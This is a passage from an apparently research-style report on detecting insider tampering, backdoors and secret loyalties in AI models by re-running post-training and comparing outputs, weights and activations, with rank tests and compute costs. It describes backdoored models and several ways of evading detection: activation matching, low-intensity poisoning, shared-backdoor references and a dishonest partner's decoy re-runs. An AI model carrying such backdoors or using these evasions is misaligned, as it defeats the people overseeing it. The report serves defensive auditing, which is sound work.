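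The second party can also use probabilities to search for suspicious replies. It samples replies from the official model, computes the probability of each whole reply under both models, and sorts the replies by the ratio of the official model's probability to the second model's. The official model is far more likely than the second model to produce the replies at the top. Many will rank high for innocuous reasons, such as an opening phrase that the official model uses more often, so someone still has to read them.

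The average difference between the two models in ordinary conversation is of little use, because an insider can train a model not to drift in such conversation, as Lamerton and Roger did with their secretly loyal models. The second party should look at the largest divergences on individual prompts, though these will reveal a backdoor only if some prompt comes close to its trigger.

### Changes in the weights

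With both sets of weights, the second party no longer depends on its choice of prompts. Let θ₀ be the base weights, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes that the official run and the second run made to them. The size of a change, ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The angle between the changes shows whether the two runs moved the weights in similar directions. The distance between the finished models combines size and angle:

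‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖² = ‖Δ₁‖² + ‖Δ₂‖² − 2‖Δ₁‖‖Δ₂‖cos φ,

where φ is the angle. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units, the finished models are 0 apart when the directions match and about 14 apart when they are at right angles.

Weight distance showed that the researchers had started from the wrong OLMo checkpoint. After supervised fine-tuning, their model was 4,955 units from the institute's, while two of their own models with different seeds were 42.6 units apart. A change of seed could not explain the 4,955-unit gap, and the researchers traced the institute's model to another checkpoint in the same public repository. When they started from that checkpoint, their model ended up 15.6 units from the institute's.

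Distance can also help check which seed a stage used. When the researchers repeated preference optimization from the institute's fine-tuned model with the institute's seed, their model ended up 1.72 units from the institute's. Two of the researchers' runs with identical inputs were 1.67 units apart, and two with different seeds were a little over 3 apart. This is much weaker evidence than an exact replay, but it supports the claim that the institute ran the stage as described.

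Where the weights differ can also be informative, especially if the project saved the official model's last training checkpoint. Subtracting that checkpoint from the released weights should leave zero everywhere. If an insider edited a few layers afterwards, only those layers will differ. If the insider merged in a LoRA patch, each affected matrix will differ by a low-rank matrix, so a few directions will account for nearly all of the change. Comparing the released weights with the second model's would show these patterns less clearly, because the second model's own post-training also changed its weights.

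The main weakness of weight comparison is that the distance between two models' weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave. The twelve pairs with the same base, data and seed ended about 9 units apart on average, yet their corrected profile correlation was 0.9999. A backdoor might need a weight change no larger than those 9 units. In a same-specification re-run, the two parties also use different data, so the distance should be large, and it will be hard to tell which part of it deserves attention.

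Some researchers train a classifier to recognize backdoored models from statistics of their weights. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested one that had won a detection competition. Its accuracy on a set of backdoored hate-speech classifiers fell from 100% to 0% when the attacker changed only how intensely the model trained on the poisoned data. With a high learning rate and many passes through the data, the weights moved much further than in the examples the detector had learned from. Simply measuring the distance from a clean second model would probably have made such a backdoor easier to notice. But an attacker can also train less intensely, using little poisoned data and a low learning rate and stopping as soon as the backdoor works. These were small text classifiers, so the exact figures may not carry over to assistants.

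### Activations

As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Two models' activations can differ even when their replies look the same. Comparing the internals of related models is called model diffing. One technique uses a crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of features from both models' activations. Researchers then look for features that mainly one of the models uses.

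A simpler method compares the models along one direction whose meaning is known. *Identically Trained Language Models* finds a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. A prompt's position along this direction indicates how strongly the model represents the prompt as something to refuse. To confirm that the direction affects refusals, the researchers edited each of twelve models so that no layer could write to it. The share of plain harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose from 22–30% to 80–98%.

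The best layer and token position for finding the direction varied among the twelve models. When the researchers used the same layer and position for all of them, the edit still raised the rate to at least 90% in eight models, but only to 43–51% in the four that shared one of the base models. A second party that compares activations at one fixed place could therefore mistake a shift in location for a change in behavior. It also needs examples of the behavior to find the direction, and it won't have them for an unknown backdoor.

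### Activation-matched fine-tuning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that does not require knowing the trigger or the hidden behavior. It starts with the suspect model and a reference model believed to be clean. When post-training is repeated, the official model would be the suspect and a copy of the second model the reference.

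The first step is to run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and save its activations. Haselhorst and colleagues took these prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then fine-tuned the reference to reproduce the saved activations by minimizing

the average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖hₗᴿ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²,

where hₗᴿ and hₗˢ are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l. The suspect's weights stay fixed. This training removes most of the innocent differences in how the two models process ordinary text. It gives the reference no reason to learn a backdoor, because a backdoor that stays dormant on ordinary prompts has almost no effect on the activations being copied.

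Next, both models process a new set of prompts, with no need to generate replies. The score for each prompt is the remaining mismatch at its last token, summed over layers. One version of the score adds up the distances between the activations. Another adds up 1 − cos(hₗᴿ, hₗˢ), which compares only their direction. A high score means the suspect is doing something on this prompt that the reference did not learn from ordinary prompts.

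Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. For each group they report a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its average lies above the norm. With the cosine version, prompts containing the real trigger had z-scores from 7 to 205 in eight backdoored models.

An auditor would not know the real trigger, so the results for prompts similar to it are more useful. One model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor but still scored about 6. Another model favored redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers each scored about 3, so the ranking gave clues to both halves of the condition. A secret loyalty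 may well depend on a similar combination, so this result is encouraging for anyone looking for one.

The pool of prompts still has to include something close to the trigger. Another language model wrote most of the 518 groups with no information about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few groups near the triggers by hand, so the search looks somewhat easier than it would be in practice. Letting the suspect model generate text without a prompt can provide more candidates. One of 512 such texts from the Harry Potter model was a question about the books, and it had the second-highest score.

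### Two models post-trained separately

In most of these tests, the suspect model had been fine-tuned from the reference or from a closely related model. The test closest to a second post-training run used two backdoored versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, made for a 2024 competition. Their creators had poisoned the preference data so that a secret string would disable the model's refusals. The reference was the standard Llama-2 chat model, which was post-trained separately from the same base model.

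Nearly all the highest-ranked groups were harmful requests, with z-scores of about 4 to 6. For one backdoored model, requests for cyberattack methods scored 5.8 and requests for explosives 4.7; for the other, requests for help with threats scored 6.1. The method did not reveal the secret string, which was arbitrary and had no related phrases to test. Haselhorst and colleagues nevertheless conclude that someone had deliberately tampered with the refusals.

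That conclusion is hard to accept on this evidence alone. The researchers concede that they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from ordinary differences in safety training, but they consider the effect too large and too concentrated to be innocent. However, two clean models with separate safety training are also likely to differ most on harmful requests, because their developers may disagree about what to refuse. Settling the question would require applying the method to two clean Llama-2 models with separate post-training and seeing how high the same groups score.

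Separate post-training also raised the background mismatch. The average cosine score across the 518 groups was about 0.025 for the Llama-2 models, roughly 15 times the 0.0017 for the Harry Potter model. A faint signal near the trigger could be undetectable against that background. A second party that repeats post-training on the same data should have less trouble with this than one that replaces the data, although nobody appears to have measured the difference.

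The researchers tried the method on a clean model, which they had fine-tuned with the same pipeline as their backdoored models but without any poison. The mismatches were smaller overall, and the four highest-ranked groups had no common theme. When they repeated the matching with a different seed for choosing the ordinary prompts, three of the four groups dropped considerably, including the one that had been first, and prompts about Steve Jobs now scored highly for no apparent reason. Most of the high scores were therefore noise. A few persisted, perhaps because the fine-tuning data consisted of short, stilted exchanges and had changed the model in real but harmless ways.

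A second party should repeat the matching with several seeds and take seriously only the groups that keep scoring highly. Even these may reflect harmless effects of the training data. The clean control used a model fine-tuned from the reference, so it does not show how two clean models would compare if they were post-trained separately.

### Choosing a reference, and evading the method

The method depends on the reference being clean. If the official model and the reference share a backdoor, their activations can match on the trigger, and the score stays low. If only the reference has the backdoor, the score rises even though the official model is clean, because a mismatch does not show which model is abnormal. Comparing the official model with several references and counting only the spikes that appear in every comparison removes some false alarms, but it lets a single reference that shares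 the official model's backdoor hide it.

A model from another developer would be unlikely to share a backdoor hidden in the project's base weights, but it is a less sensitive reference. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests on Qwen models with Llama 3.1 as the reference. The z-scores for the real triggers fell from about 8 and 10 to 4 and 3, and almost no related groups remained in the top ten. The second party could use both its own model, for sensitivity, and an unrelated one, for some protection against tampering in the shared base. The extra computing is modest, because each matching takes about as much as a short fine-tuning run.

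An insider who knows about the method can try to evade it by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor. With a mild penalty for activation differences on ordinary prompts and near misses, the "harry potter" group dropped from first place to 31st of 518, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggers and misfired on 8% of other inputs. Stronger penalties weakened the backdoor further. They take this as tentative evidence that evasion ruins the backdoor. But an insider might be satisfied with sabotage that works half the time, and a test on one backdoor can't show what a more skilled attacker could achieve.

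All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and none was a reasoning model or used a mixture of experts, as many frontier models do. The score also uses only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a behavior that begins well into a long reply. To check an official model that works for hours as an agent, the second party would have to score its activations throughout the task, which nobody has yet tested with this method.

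## How much untampered runs have been found to differ

Most measurements come from re-runs on the same data, in which only the seeds change. They suggest that small models post-trained from the same base behave very similarly if the seed affects only the order of the examples. Replacing even part of the training data makes a much larger difference, but there is less evidence about how large.

The most detailed study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), used 25 collections of pretraining data and, for each, three published base models of one billion weights that differed in pretraining seed. It post-trained each of these 75 bases twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which gave 150 models. Each model then wrote 20 replies to each of 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, and a judge model labeled the refusals.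 The table gives the correlations between pairs of response profiles, corrected for sampling noise. The three rows marked with an asterisk come from only one of the 25 collections.

| What two models have in common | What differs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, post-training data | Order of post-training examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data and seed, post-training data* | Pretraining carried out separately | 0.844 |
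| Pretraining data, post-training data | Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Post-training data | Pretraining data and seed | 0.779 |
| Base model* | Safety data in supervised fine-tuning | 0.558 |
| Pretraining data* | Pretraining seed and safety data | 0.470 |

### New seeds on the same data

The first row is the closest to a same-data re-run. Correlations for individual pairs of models from the same base ranged from 0.966 to 0.994, while the highest for models from separate bases was 0.863. Smaller models gave nearly the same result, with averages of 0.988 at 150 million weights and 0.981 at 300 million.

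Models with a correlation this high can still differ visibly on single prompts. In one group of twelve models, a model's compliance rates across prompts had a standard deviation σ of about 34 percentage points after removing sampling noise. If two models have the same average and σ, the gap between their rates on a prompt has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)), where r is their correlation. In this group, r was 0.985 for models from the same base, which gives about 6 points, and 0.814 for models from separate pretraining runs, which gives about 21 points.

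Complete reversals, in which one model complied with a prompt at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%, occurred once in 240,825 comparisons of one prompt between two models from the same base. Between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, they occurred on about one prompt in 480. If these figures hold for larger models, a second party that re-ran training on the official data and found several such reversals would have good reason to investigate.

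Smaller differences were common. Prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model also did so on the other model from the same base in 75.0% of cases, compared with 60.9% for a model from a separate pretraining run. Some of the prompts that missed the threshold still worked around 88% of the time, and some missed it because of sampling noise.

Of the study's 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs post-trained from the same base model and 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs. When the most effective template differed between models with the same base, the top templates were probably nearly tied in most cases. A new post-training seed reversed the order of two templates only 2.2% of the time when one led the other by 10 to 20 points.

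The researchers also attributed 49% of the variance in the models' average compliance rates to the pretraining data, 32% to the choice of base model within those data, and 19% (uncertainty interval 11 to 37%) to the post-training seed. These shares depend on how varied the 25 data collections were, so the absolute spread among models from the same base is more useful to a second party. By the judge's labels, the average compliance rates of such models had a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. The difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 3 points (√2 × 2.1), so two untampered models would be more than 6 points apart roughly one time in 20.

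That spread varied by type of prompt. Starting from one fine-tuned copy of OLMo 2 1B, the researchers ran preference optimization with three different seeds. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts look harmful but are harmless, the three models refused 29.7%, 30.9% and 37.3% of the time. On StrongREJECT, whose requests are plainly harmful, refusal rates varied by only 2.8 points. This fits the expectation that untampered runs differ most on borderline requests. When the researchers repeated preference optimization from the same copy with an identical seed, no refusal rate changed by more than 1.6 points.

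These runs were part of the attempt to reproduce the Allen Institute's post-training of OLMo 2 1B, the closest of these experiments to a check by an outside party. Once the researchers had the right base weights, their model correlated with the institute's at 0.990 after correction for noise.

One of the seven sets of prompts still showed a 5.2-point gap in refusal rates. To explain it, they repeated only preference optimization, starting from the institute's fine-tuned model and using the institute's seed. All seven rates then came within 1.0 point. Most of the gap had therefore come from differences between the two fine-tuned models, even though their refusal rates had been within 0.8 points of each other on every set. Small differences after one stage can grow in the next, so models that agree closely at an intermediate checkpoint may agree less closely at the end.

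Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found a wider spread. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two sets of ordinary instructions, with five seeds for each combination. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes through its data, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds.

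Part of this range is sampling noise. With one reply to each of 440 prompts, the standard error can be as high as 2 points, and the range of five such measurements would then average about 4.6 points even if the models were identical. This was also the widest of many ranges. More importantly, the training data contained no safety examples, so Fraser and colleagues measured how unevenly ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, whereas a second party repeating post-training would be training refusals into the model.

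Models with similar average scores can also disagree on individual items. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned an older text classifier, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds per task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points, but pairs of models gave the same answer on an average of 94.8% of questions. Agreement ranged from 68% to 98% across tasks, and larger training sets were weakly associated with closer agreement. The classifiers' new output layers started from random values, a source of variation that a chat model does not have, so these figures are mainly a warning against relying on averages.

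The 0.984 figure is probably too optimistic for a frontier project. The seed in that study controlled only the order of the examples, and post-training stopped before reinforcement learning, where a new seed also changes the outputs the model trains on. The study also measured only refusal, and two models that refuse the same jailbreaks could still differ in the code they write or in how they answer political questions.

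### Which weights the runs change

Two runs from the same base also tend to change some of the same weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, counting preference optimization as a form of it. They treated a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, and found that 68.5 to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. After more than 8,000 reinforcement learning updates, 86.0% of the weights in DeepSeek's R1-Zero still matched the base model's.

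Mukherjee and colleagues ran direct preference optimization twice from the fine-tuned 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model, with different seeds, to find out whether the same weights change each time. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. The second run changed 60.5% of the weights that the first had changed, compared with the 36.7% expected if it had picked weights at random.

A second test used different data, replacing Tülu 3's preference pairs with pairs built from solutions to mathematics problems. The mathematics run changed only 14.6% of the weights, and the original run had also changed 67.1% of these, again compared with 36.7% expected by chance. In a third test, which started from another model, the seed, data and algorithm all differed. The run that changed more weights also changed 59.1% of the weights that the other run changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

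The overlap therefore exceeds chance even when the training is quite different, which suggests that the shared starting point influences which weights change. But when two runs differed only in their seed, about 40% of the weights that one run changed were left unchanged by the other. A second party should therefore expect a very large number of weights that only the official run changed, which is not by itself a sign of tampering.

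Each comparison used a single pair of runs. The percentages can't be used to rank the three tests by similarity, because both the chance level and the highest possible overlap depend on how many weights each run changed. A weight that one run raised and the other lowered also counts as overlap. In *Identically Trained Language Models*, models that differed in their post-training seed ended about 35 units apart, roughly four times as far as pairs with the same seed, but still behaved very similarly.

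### New data on the same base

A same-specification re-run replaces all the post-training data. The closest measurement comes from an appendix to *Identically Trained Language Models*, in which the researchers replaced only the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning, 110,800 of 866,138 rows (about 13%). The new rows came from other public sources and contained the same number of refusals of harmful requests. The preference data stayed the same and still included some of the prompts removed from fine-tuning.

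Changing the safety data had a far larger effect than changing the seed. Models from the same base but with different safety data correlated at 0.558. The researchers had predicted a figure above 0.811, the average for models with separate pretraining seeds and the same post-training. The new safety data also reduced the average compliance rate from 49% to 25%, according to the judge's labels. Both datasets taught the models to refuse harmful requests, so two honest teams could easily have chosen either one.

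The disagreement depended heavily on the source of the test prompts. On 1,212 jailbreaks from the HarmBench benchmark, models from the same base with different safety data correlated at 0.821, slightly above the 0.773 for models with the same safety data but separate pretraining runs. On 2,000 prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, the correlation fell to 0.390. The original safety data included nearly 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak, and the replacement had none.

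The researchers made this split after seeing the results, but the explanation is plausible. Two models disagree most on a type of prompt that one model's training covered in detail and the other's did not. Two parties that collect their own data should therefore compare what their datasets cover before interpreting a gap. If only one dataset included many disguised requests for malware, for example, that alone could explain why the models treat such requests differently.

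Changing the safety data also made it harder to recognize a shared base from behavior. Using all the prompts, the researchers matched each of twelve models with new safety data to the right base among 75 candidates, but the margins were thin. The uncorrected correlation averaged 0.530 for the right base and 0.501 for the best wrong one. With 50 random prompts, the match was right only 14% of the time, compared with 98% when the safety data were the same. To confirm the base of a same-specification re-run, a project should rely on the hash of the weights instead.

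Training replies, as well as prompts, affect how a model behaves. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the same harmless instructions in two separate runs, first with the answers supplied with the datasets and later with the model's own answers. The model trained on its own answers fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests. Keeping the official prompts but generating new replies is therefore a bigger change to the run than it may appear.

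### Opinions, and whether the base or the data decides

Political opinions are a particular concern for a joint project, because a secret loyalty might look like a slight political lean. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how strongly such a lean depends on the training data. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0 to 100%.

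Among replies that match only one of two groups' majority answers, the agreement score is the share that match the first group's. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on the different data mixtures produced models whose scores for agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The base model was the same throughout, so the training data almost completely determined this behavior.

The models also exaggerated the imbalance in their data when they answered reworded versions of the training questions without reasoning first. If a mixture contained 60% of one group's answers, the model tended to side with that group more than 60% of the time. If one party's data leaned 55 to 45 toward one side of a set of questions and the other party's leaned 55 to 45 the other way, the finished models would tend to be more than 10 points apart, even if neither party intended any lean. Letting the models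 reason before they answered reduced the exaggeration. On questions absent from training, the lean was weaker but still followed the data.

Liu and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning alone with four sequences that added preference optimization, reinforcement learning or both. The choice of sequence affected the exaggeration more than the choice among the three base models did. Sequences that ended with reinforcement learning produced less exaggeration than those that ended with preference optimization, so two parties that use the same kinds of data in a different order could end up with noticeably different models.

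Models with similar opinions could respond differently to attempts to change them. Among Llama models that leaned Republican after two stages of training, an intervention called Override changed 10% of answers in those that had been neutral after the first stage, and 2% in those that had leaned Republican from the start. The second group may have leaned further, because the comparison grouped all scores below 0.4 together. Still, testing only plain questions could miss a difference that appears when a user pushes back.

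All the training data were opinion questions, which would be a small part of a real dataset, so an ordinary assistant's opinions might depend less on its post-training data than these models' did.

*Identically Trained Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues, which found that cognitive biases depend more on the base model than on the instruction data. The paper's own main result is similar, but holds only when all the models receive the same post-training. The researchers limited their conclusion to that case after seeing how much the safety data mattered.

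One way to reconcile these findings is that post-training data largely determine the behavior they directly address, while the base model has more influence over the rest. Post-training seldom addresses cognitive biases explicitly, whereas the models in the opinion study had trained on the survey questions themselves. The gap between the HarmBench and WildJailbreak results also fits this explanation.

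If this is right, two untampered models trained on separate data might agree fairly well on an obscure topic that neither dataset covers, because both would still behave like the shared base. That would help an auditor looking for a loyalty to a little-known official. But in the underspecification experiments, models diverged on unfamiliar inputs even when they started from the same checkpoint, and a single jailbreak benchmark is not enough to settle the question.

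### Re-runs that still need measuring

The most serious gap in this evidence is that none of these studies compares the response profiles of two large reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their seeds. The Olmo 3 team's repeated run showed only that benchmark scores were similar. Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that repeated runs behave alike. It is also unclear how much the disagreement among the 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* would make finished assistants differ on individual prompts.

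The correlation of 0.558 is probably the most relevant figure for same-specification re-runs, but a complete re-run could give a higher or lower one. The two sets of models shared their code, their preference data and 87% of their fine-tuning data, and replacing those as well would probably lower the correlation further. But the researchers chose the new safety data without a shared written specification, and a detailed one might have kept the models more similar. They also don't report how often the models reversed completely on a prompt, which would be especially useful to someone looking for a backdoor.

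There is the least evidence on own-specification re-runs. The gaps between Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models are a poor guide, because their developer intended the two to differ. The partners could learn more by comparing assistants that different organizations have built on the same open base. For instance, Meta and the Allen Institute have each post-trained Llama 3.1 405B. The two assistants were not meant to follow the same specification, so the gaps between them would give a rough idea of how much two honest developers' assistants can differ.

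## Testing whether a difference exceeds ordinary variance

A party that repeats the post-training once can measure how much its model differs from the official one, but not how much clean runs normally differ from each other. Suppose the official model complies with 9 percentage points more of the unsafe requests in a test. If clean runs of the recipe usually differ by 3 points, the gap needs an explanation. But it may also be ordinary variance, since Fraser and colleagues found gaps of up to 9 points between fine-tuned models that differed only in their seeds. The party also can't tell from two models which one is unusual.

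Sampling more replies measures the 9 points more precisely but doesn't show how much other runs would differ. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts results from a single seed when measurements within one run can bound the error, as they can for a program's speed, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy from training, because differences between seeds can be much larger than that.

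*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports training a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. It estimates that establishing its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version, and that a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Other measures varied much less. The model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, and the length of its reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. Tampering would be easier to detect on steady measures like these, but a second party would have to repeat the training several times to learn which measures are steady. Few researchers do this. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning large models, and uses only three seeds.

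### The rank test

Suppose the second party makes n re-runs on the same data instead of one. It then has n + 1 models, including the official one, and computes each model's average distance from the other n. If nobody has tampered and the official run differs from the re-runs only by chance, every model is equally likely to have the largest average distance, so the official model has it with probability 1/(n + 1). With 19 re-runs this is 1/20, so a party that raises an alarm only when the official model has the largest average distance will raise a false alarm in 5% of clean projects.

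More generally, if b re-runs are at least as distant as the official model, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(n + 1).

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula isn't b/n. In a clean project, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n, so b = 0 occurs by chance with probability 1/(n + 1). Using b/n would then give a p-value of zero, as if chance could never produce that result.

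All the models must go through the same calculation. Measuring every model's distance from the average of the re-runs' response profiles does not meet this requirement, because the average includes each re-run but not the official model. If σ² is the expected squared distance of a clean run from the long-run average, the expected squared distance from the average of n re-runs is σ²(1 − 1/n) for each re-run and σ²(1 + 1/n) for a clean official model. With four re-runs, these are 0.75σ² and 1.25σ², so an untampered official model would look suspicious.

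It is also a mistake to calculate the p-value by counting pairs of re-runs. Seven re-runs have 21 distances among them, but these are not independent, because each re-run contributes to six of them. If the official model's distance from the re-runs exceeds all 21, the rank test gives a p-value of 1/8, or 12.5%, whereas counting pairs would give 1/22, or under 5%.

Nineteen re-runs limit false alarms, but the test may still often miss tampering. Among small models from the same base, the average compliance rate on jailbreaks had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If this rate follows a bell curve and tampering raises the official model's rate by 2.1 points, that model will have the highest rate of the 20 only 23% of the time. The chance is 56% for a rise of 4.2 points and 85% for a rise of 6.3 points.

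Adding a few re-runs can make detection less likely. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) studies this effect in a related family of tests. Suppose a tampered model is so unusual that each clean re-run has only a 2% chance of being more distant. With 19 re-runs, detection at the 5% level requires that none be more distant, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁹, or 68%. With 38 re-runs, the requirement is the same, and the chance of detection falls to 46%. With 39, one re-run can be more distant, since 2/40 is 5%, and the chance of detection rises to 82%. A party that wants more than 19 re-runs should therefore plan for 39 or 59.

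### The price of 19 re-runs

The compute needed for this check depends almost entirely on how large post-training is relative to pretraining. The table uses the GPU-hours in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and two cases where post-training takes a larger share of the compute.

| Cost of one post-training run | 19 re-runs (5% level) | 99 re-runs (1% level) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 GPU-hours, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 95,000 GPU-hours, 3.4% of V3's total | 495,000 GPU-hours, 17.8% of V3's total |
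| 10% of pretraining | 1.9 pretraining runs | 9.9 pretraining runs |
| Equal to pretraining | 19 pretraining runs | 99 pretraining runs |

At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating V3's post-training 19 times would cost $190,000, but V3's post-training was unusually cheap. Repeating DeepSeek-R1's 19 times would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours, as much as all of V3's training.

In the middle row, a state could repeat all of training once, including pretraining, with the compute of 1.1 pretraining runs. This would also replace the base weights, which repeating only post-training cannot do. But it would again produce only one distance, with no measure of ordinary variance to compare it to, and clean models from separate pretraining runs differ more than clean models that share a base.

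The partners could divide the re-runs among themselves, but one dishonest partner could then spoil the test. If it submits a model deliberately made more distant than the official one, b rises from 0 to 1 and the p-value from 5% to 10%, so the test raises no alarm. The second party should make all the re-runs itself or check the other partners' re-runs by exactly replaying randomly chosen segments.

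### Keeping the runs interchangeable

The figure of 1/(n + 1) depends on exchangeability, which means that if the n + 1 models were unlabeled, nothing about how the teams made them would make one more likely than another to be the official one. Separate runs on the same inputs with random seeds satisfy this condition. Running them on different machines might violate it slightly, but the evidence so far is reassuring. *Identically Trained Language Models* reports two repeats of a pretraining run on the researchers' own hardware. The correlation between the two resulting models was only 0.011 higher than the correlation between one of them and the original, and the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero.

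A bigger problem is that developers usually release the best of several attempts. Suppose the project makes four attempts and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, while each of the 19 re-runs is a single attempt. Each of the 23 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the official model will have the highest score with probability 4/23, or 17%, instead of 5%. The same bias affects any measure related to the score. If the models that reason longest also score best, the official model's reasoning will tend to be unusually long.

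Averaging checkpoints could hide tampering. A merged model, such as the fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 Think, tends to lie closer to the center of the distribution than a single run does, so it will look more typical than it should if the second party compares it with unmerged re-runs.

The remedy is to repeat the whole selection procedure in every re-run. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, that would mean trying four learning rates in each of 19 repetitions of supervised fine-tuning. Those 76 runs would take about 700,000 GPU-hours, two-thirds of the time spent training the base model. According to *Olmo 3*, the team also chose among learning rates and dataset sizes in preference optimization. Where the developers relied on informal impressions, one panel could choose the best candidate from every batch without knowing which batch is official.

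The second party can save money if the winning setting beat the others by much more than results vary between seeds. Each re-run can then use only the winning setting, because it was probably chosen mostly on merit rather than for a lucky run. If the candidates were nearly tied, luck probably decided the winner, and each re-run has to repeat the whole selection process. Alternatively, the partners could fix the recipe, make 20 runs and draw lots for the official one. This makes the official run exchangeable with the others by design, but the project can't choose its best run for release.

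Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, prove limits on how much imperfect exchangeability can raise the false-alarm rate. Their results cover any measure that the tester fixes in advance and computes on each model separately. If the probability of any possible outcome differs by at most ε between the official and re-run procedures, a test with an intended false-alarm rate of α has a real rate of at most α + ε. For example, if ε is 3%, an intended rate of 5% becomes at most 8%.

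Another of their results covers the case where the project has lost some of its settings and the second party must infer them from the official model, separately for each re-run. The rate is then at most 2α if the second party draws each possible setting with the correct probability given that model. Nobody could verify either condition exactly for a large model. The bounds do suggest that small differences in procedure are tolerable, but choosing the best of four is not a small difference.

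Same-specification re-runs need their own measure of ordinary variance. If the second party replaces the data and then compares the gap with the spread of same-data re-runs, the new data alone may trigger an alarm. A proper test would need 19 more datasets, each built by a separate team from the same written description, and the official team would have to be interchangeable with those teams. This is hardly practical, so a state that relies on this kind of re-run will have to interpret the gap largely by judgment.

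### Cheaper yardsticks

A party that can't do 19 re-runs could do five and assume that a single measure, such as the refusal rate, follows a bell curve. The official model would then have to be 2.3 standard deviations above the average of the re-runs to reach the 5% level. With three re-runs the threshold is 3.4, and with 19 it is 1.8. The resulting p-value is less trustworthy than one from ranks because it depends on how often extreme values occur, which five runs are too few to show.

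Ordinary variance could also be estimated on smaller models. *Identically Trained Language Models* gives this some support, since its same-base models agreed about equally well at 150 million, 300 million and one billion weights. But those runs included no reinforcement learning. The large swings in the Greek experiment also came from a mixture-of-experts model, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* leaves open whether routing tokens among experts amplifies the effect of the seed. A second party could measure the spread at several small sizes, predict it for the full size, and make two full-size re-runs to check the prediction. If the two re-runs differ by far more than predicted, the small models can't be used to estimate variance at full size.

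Repeating only one stage takes even less compute. If all the re-runs start from the official checkpoint saved just before preference optimization, the rank test is valid for that stage, because every run, including the official one, has the same starting point. But the spread among these runs is too narrow to judge a complete second run by, because it leaves out differences that accumulated in earlier stages.

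The spread between seeds at one training stage is also a poor guide to the spread at another. Liu and colleagues repeated their opinion training with three seeds on three base models and five sequences of stages. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Direct preference optimization generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but whether this carried over to later reinforcement learning depended on the base model and the measure.

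The project's own rejected candidates provide an estimate of ordinary variance without extra training runs. They usually differ in settings as well as seeds, so their spread probably overstates that variance, making the test less likely to flag a difference. They also come from the insiders under suspicion, so they are better as a rough guide than as evidence.

### Testing many topics

A narrow loyalty would barely change an overall distance, so auditors will want results for each topic. If they test 500 topics at the 5% level, they should expect about 25 false alarms from a clean model. With 19 re-runs, the official model would be more extreme than every re-run on each of those topics, which would look striking in a report to a suspicious government.

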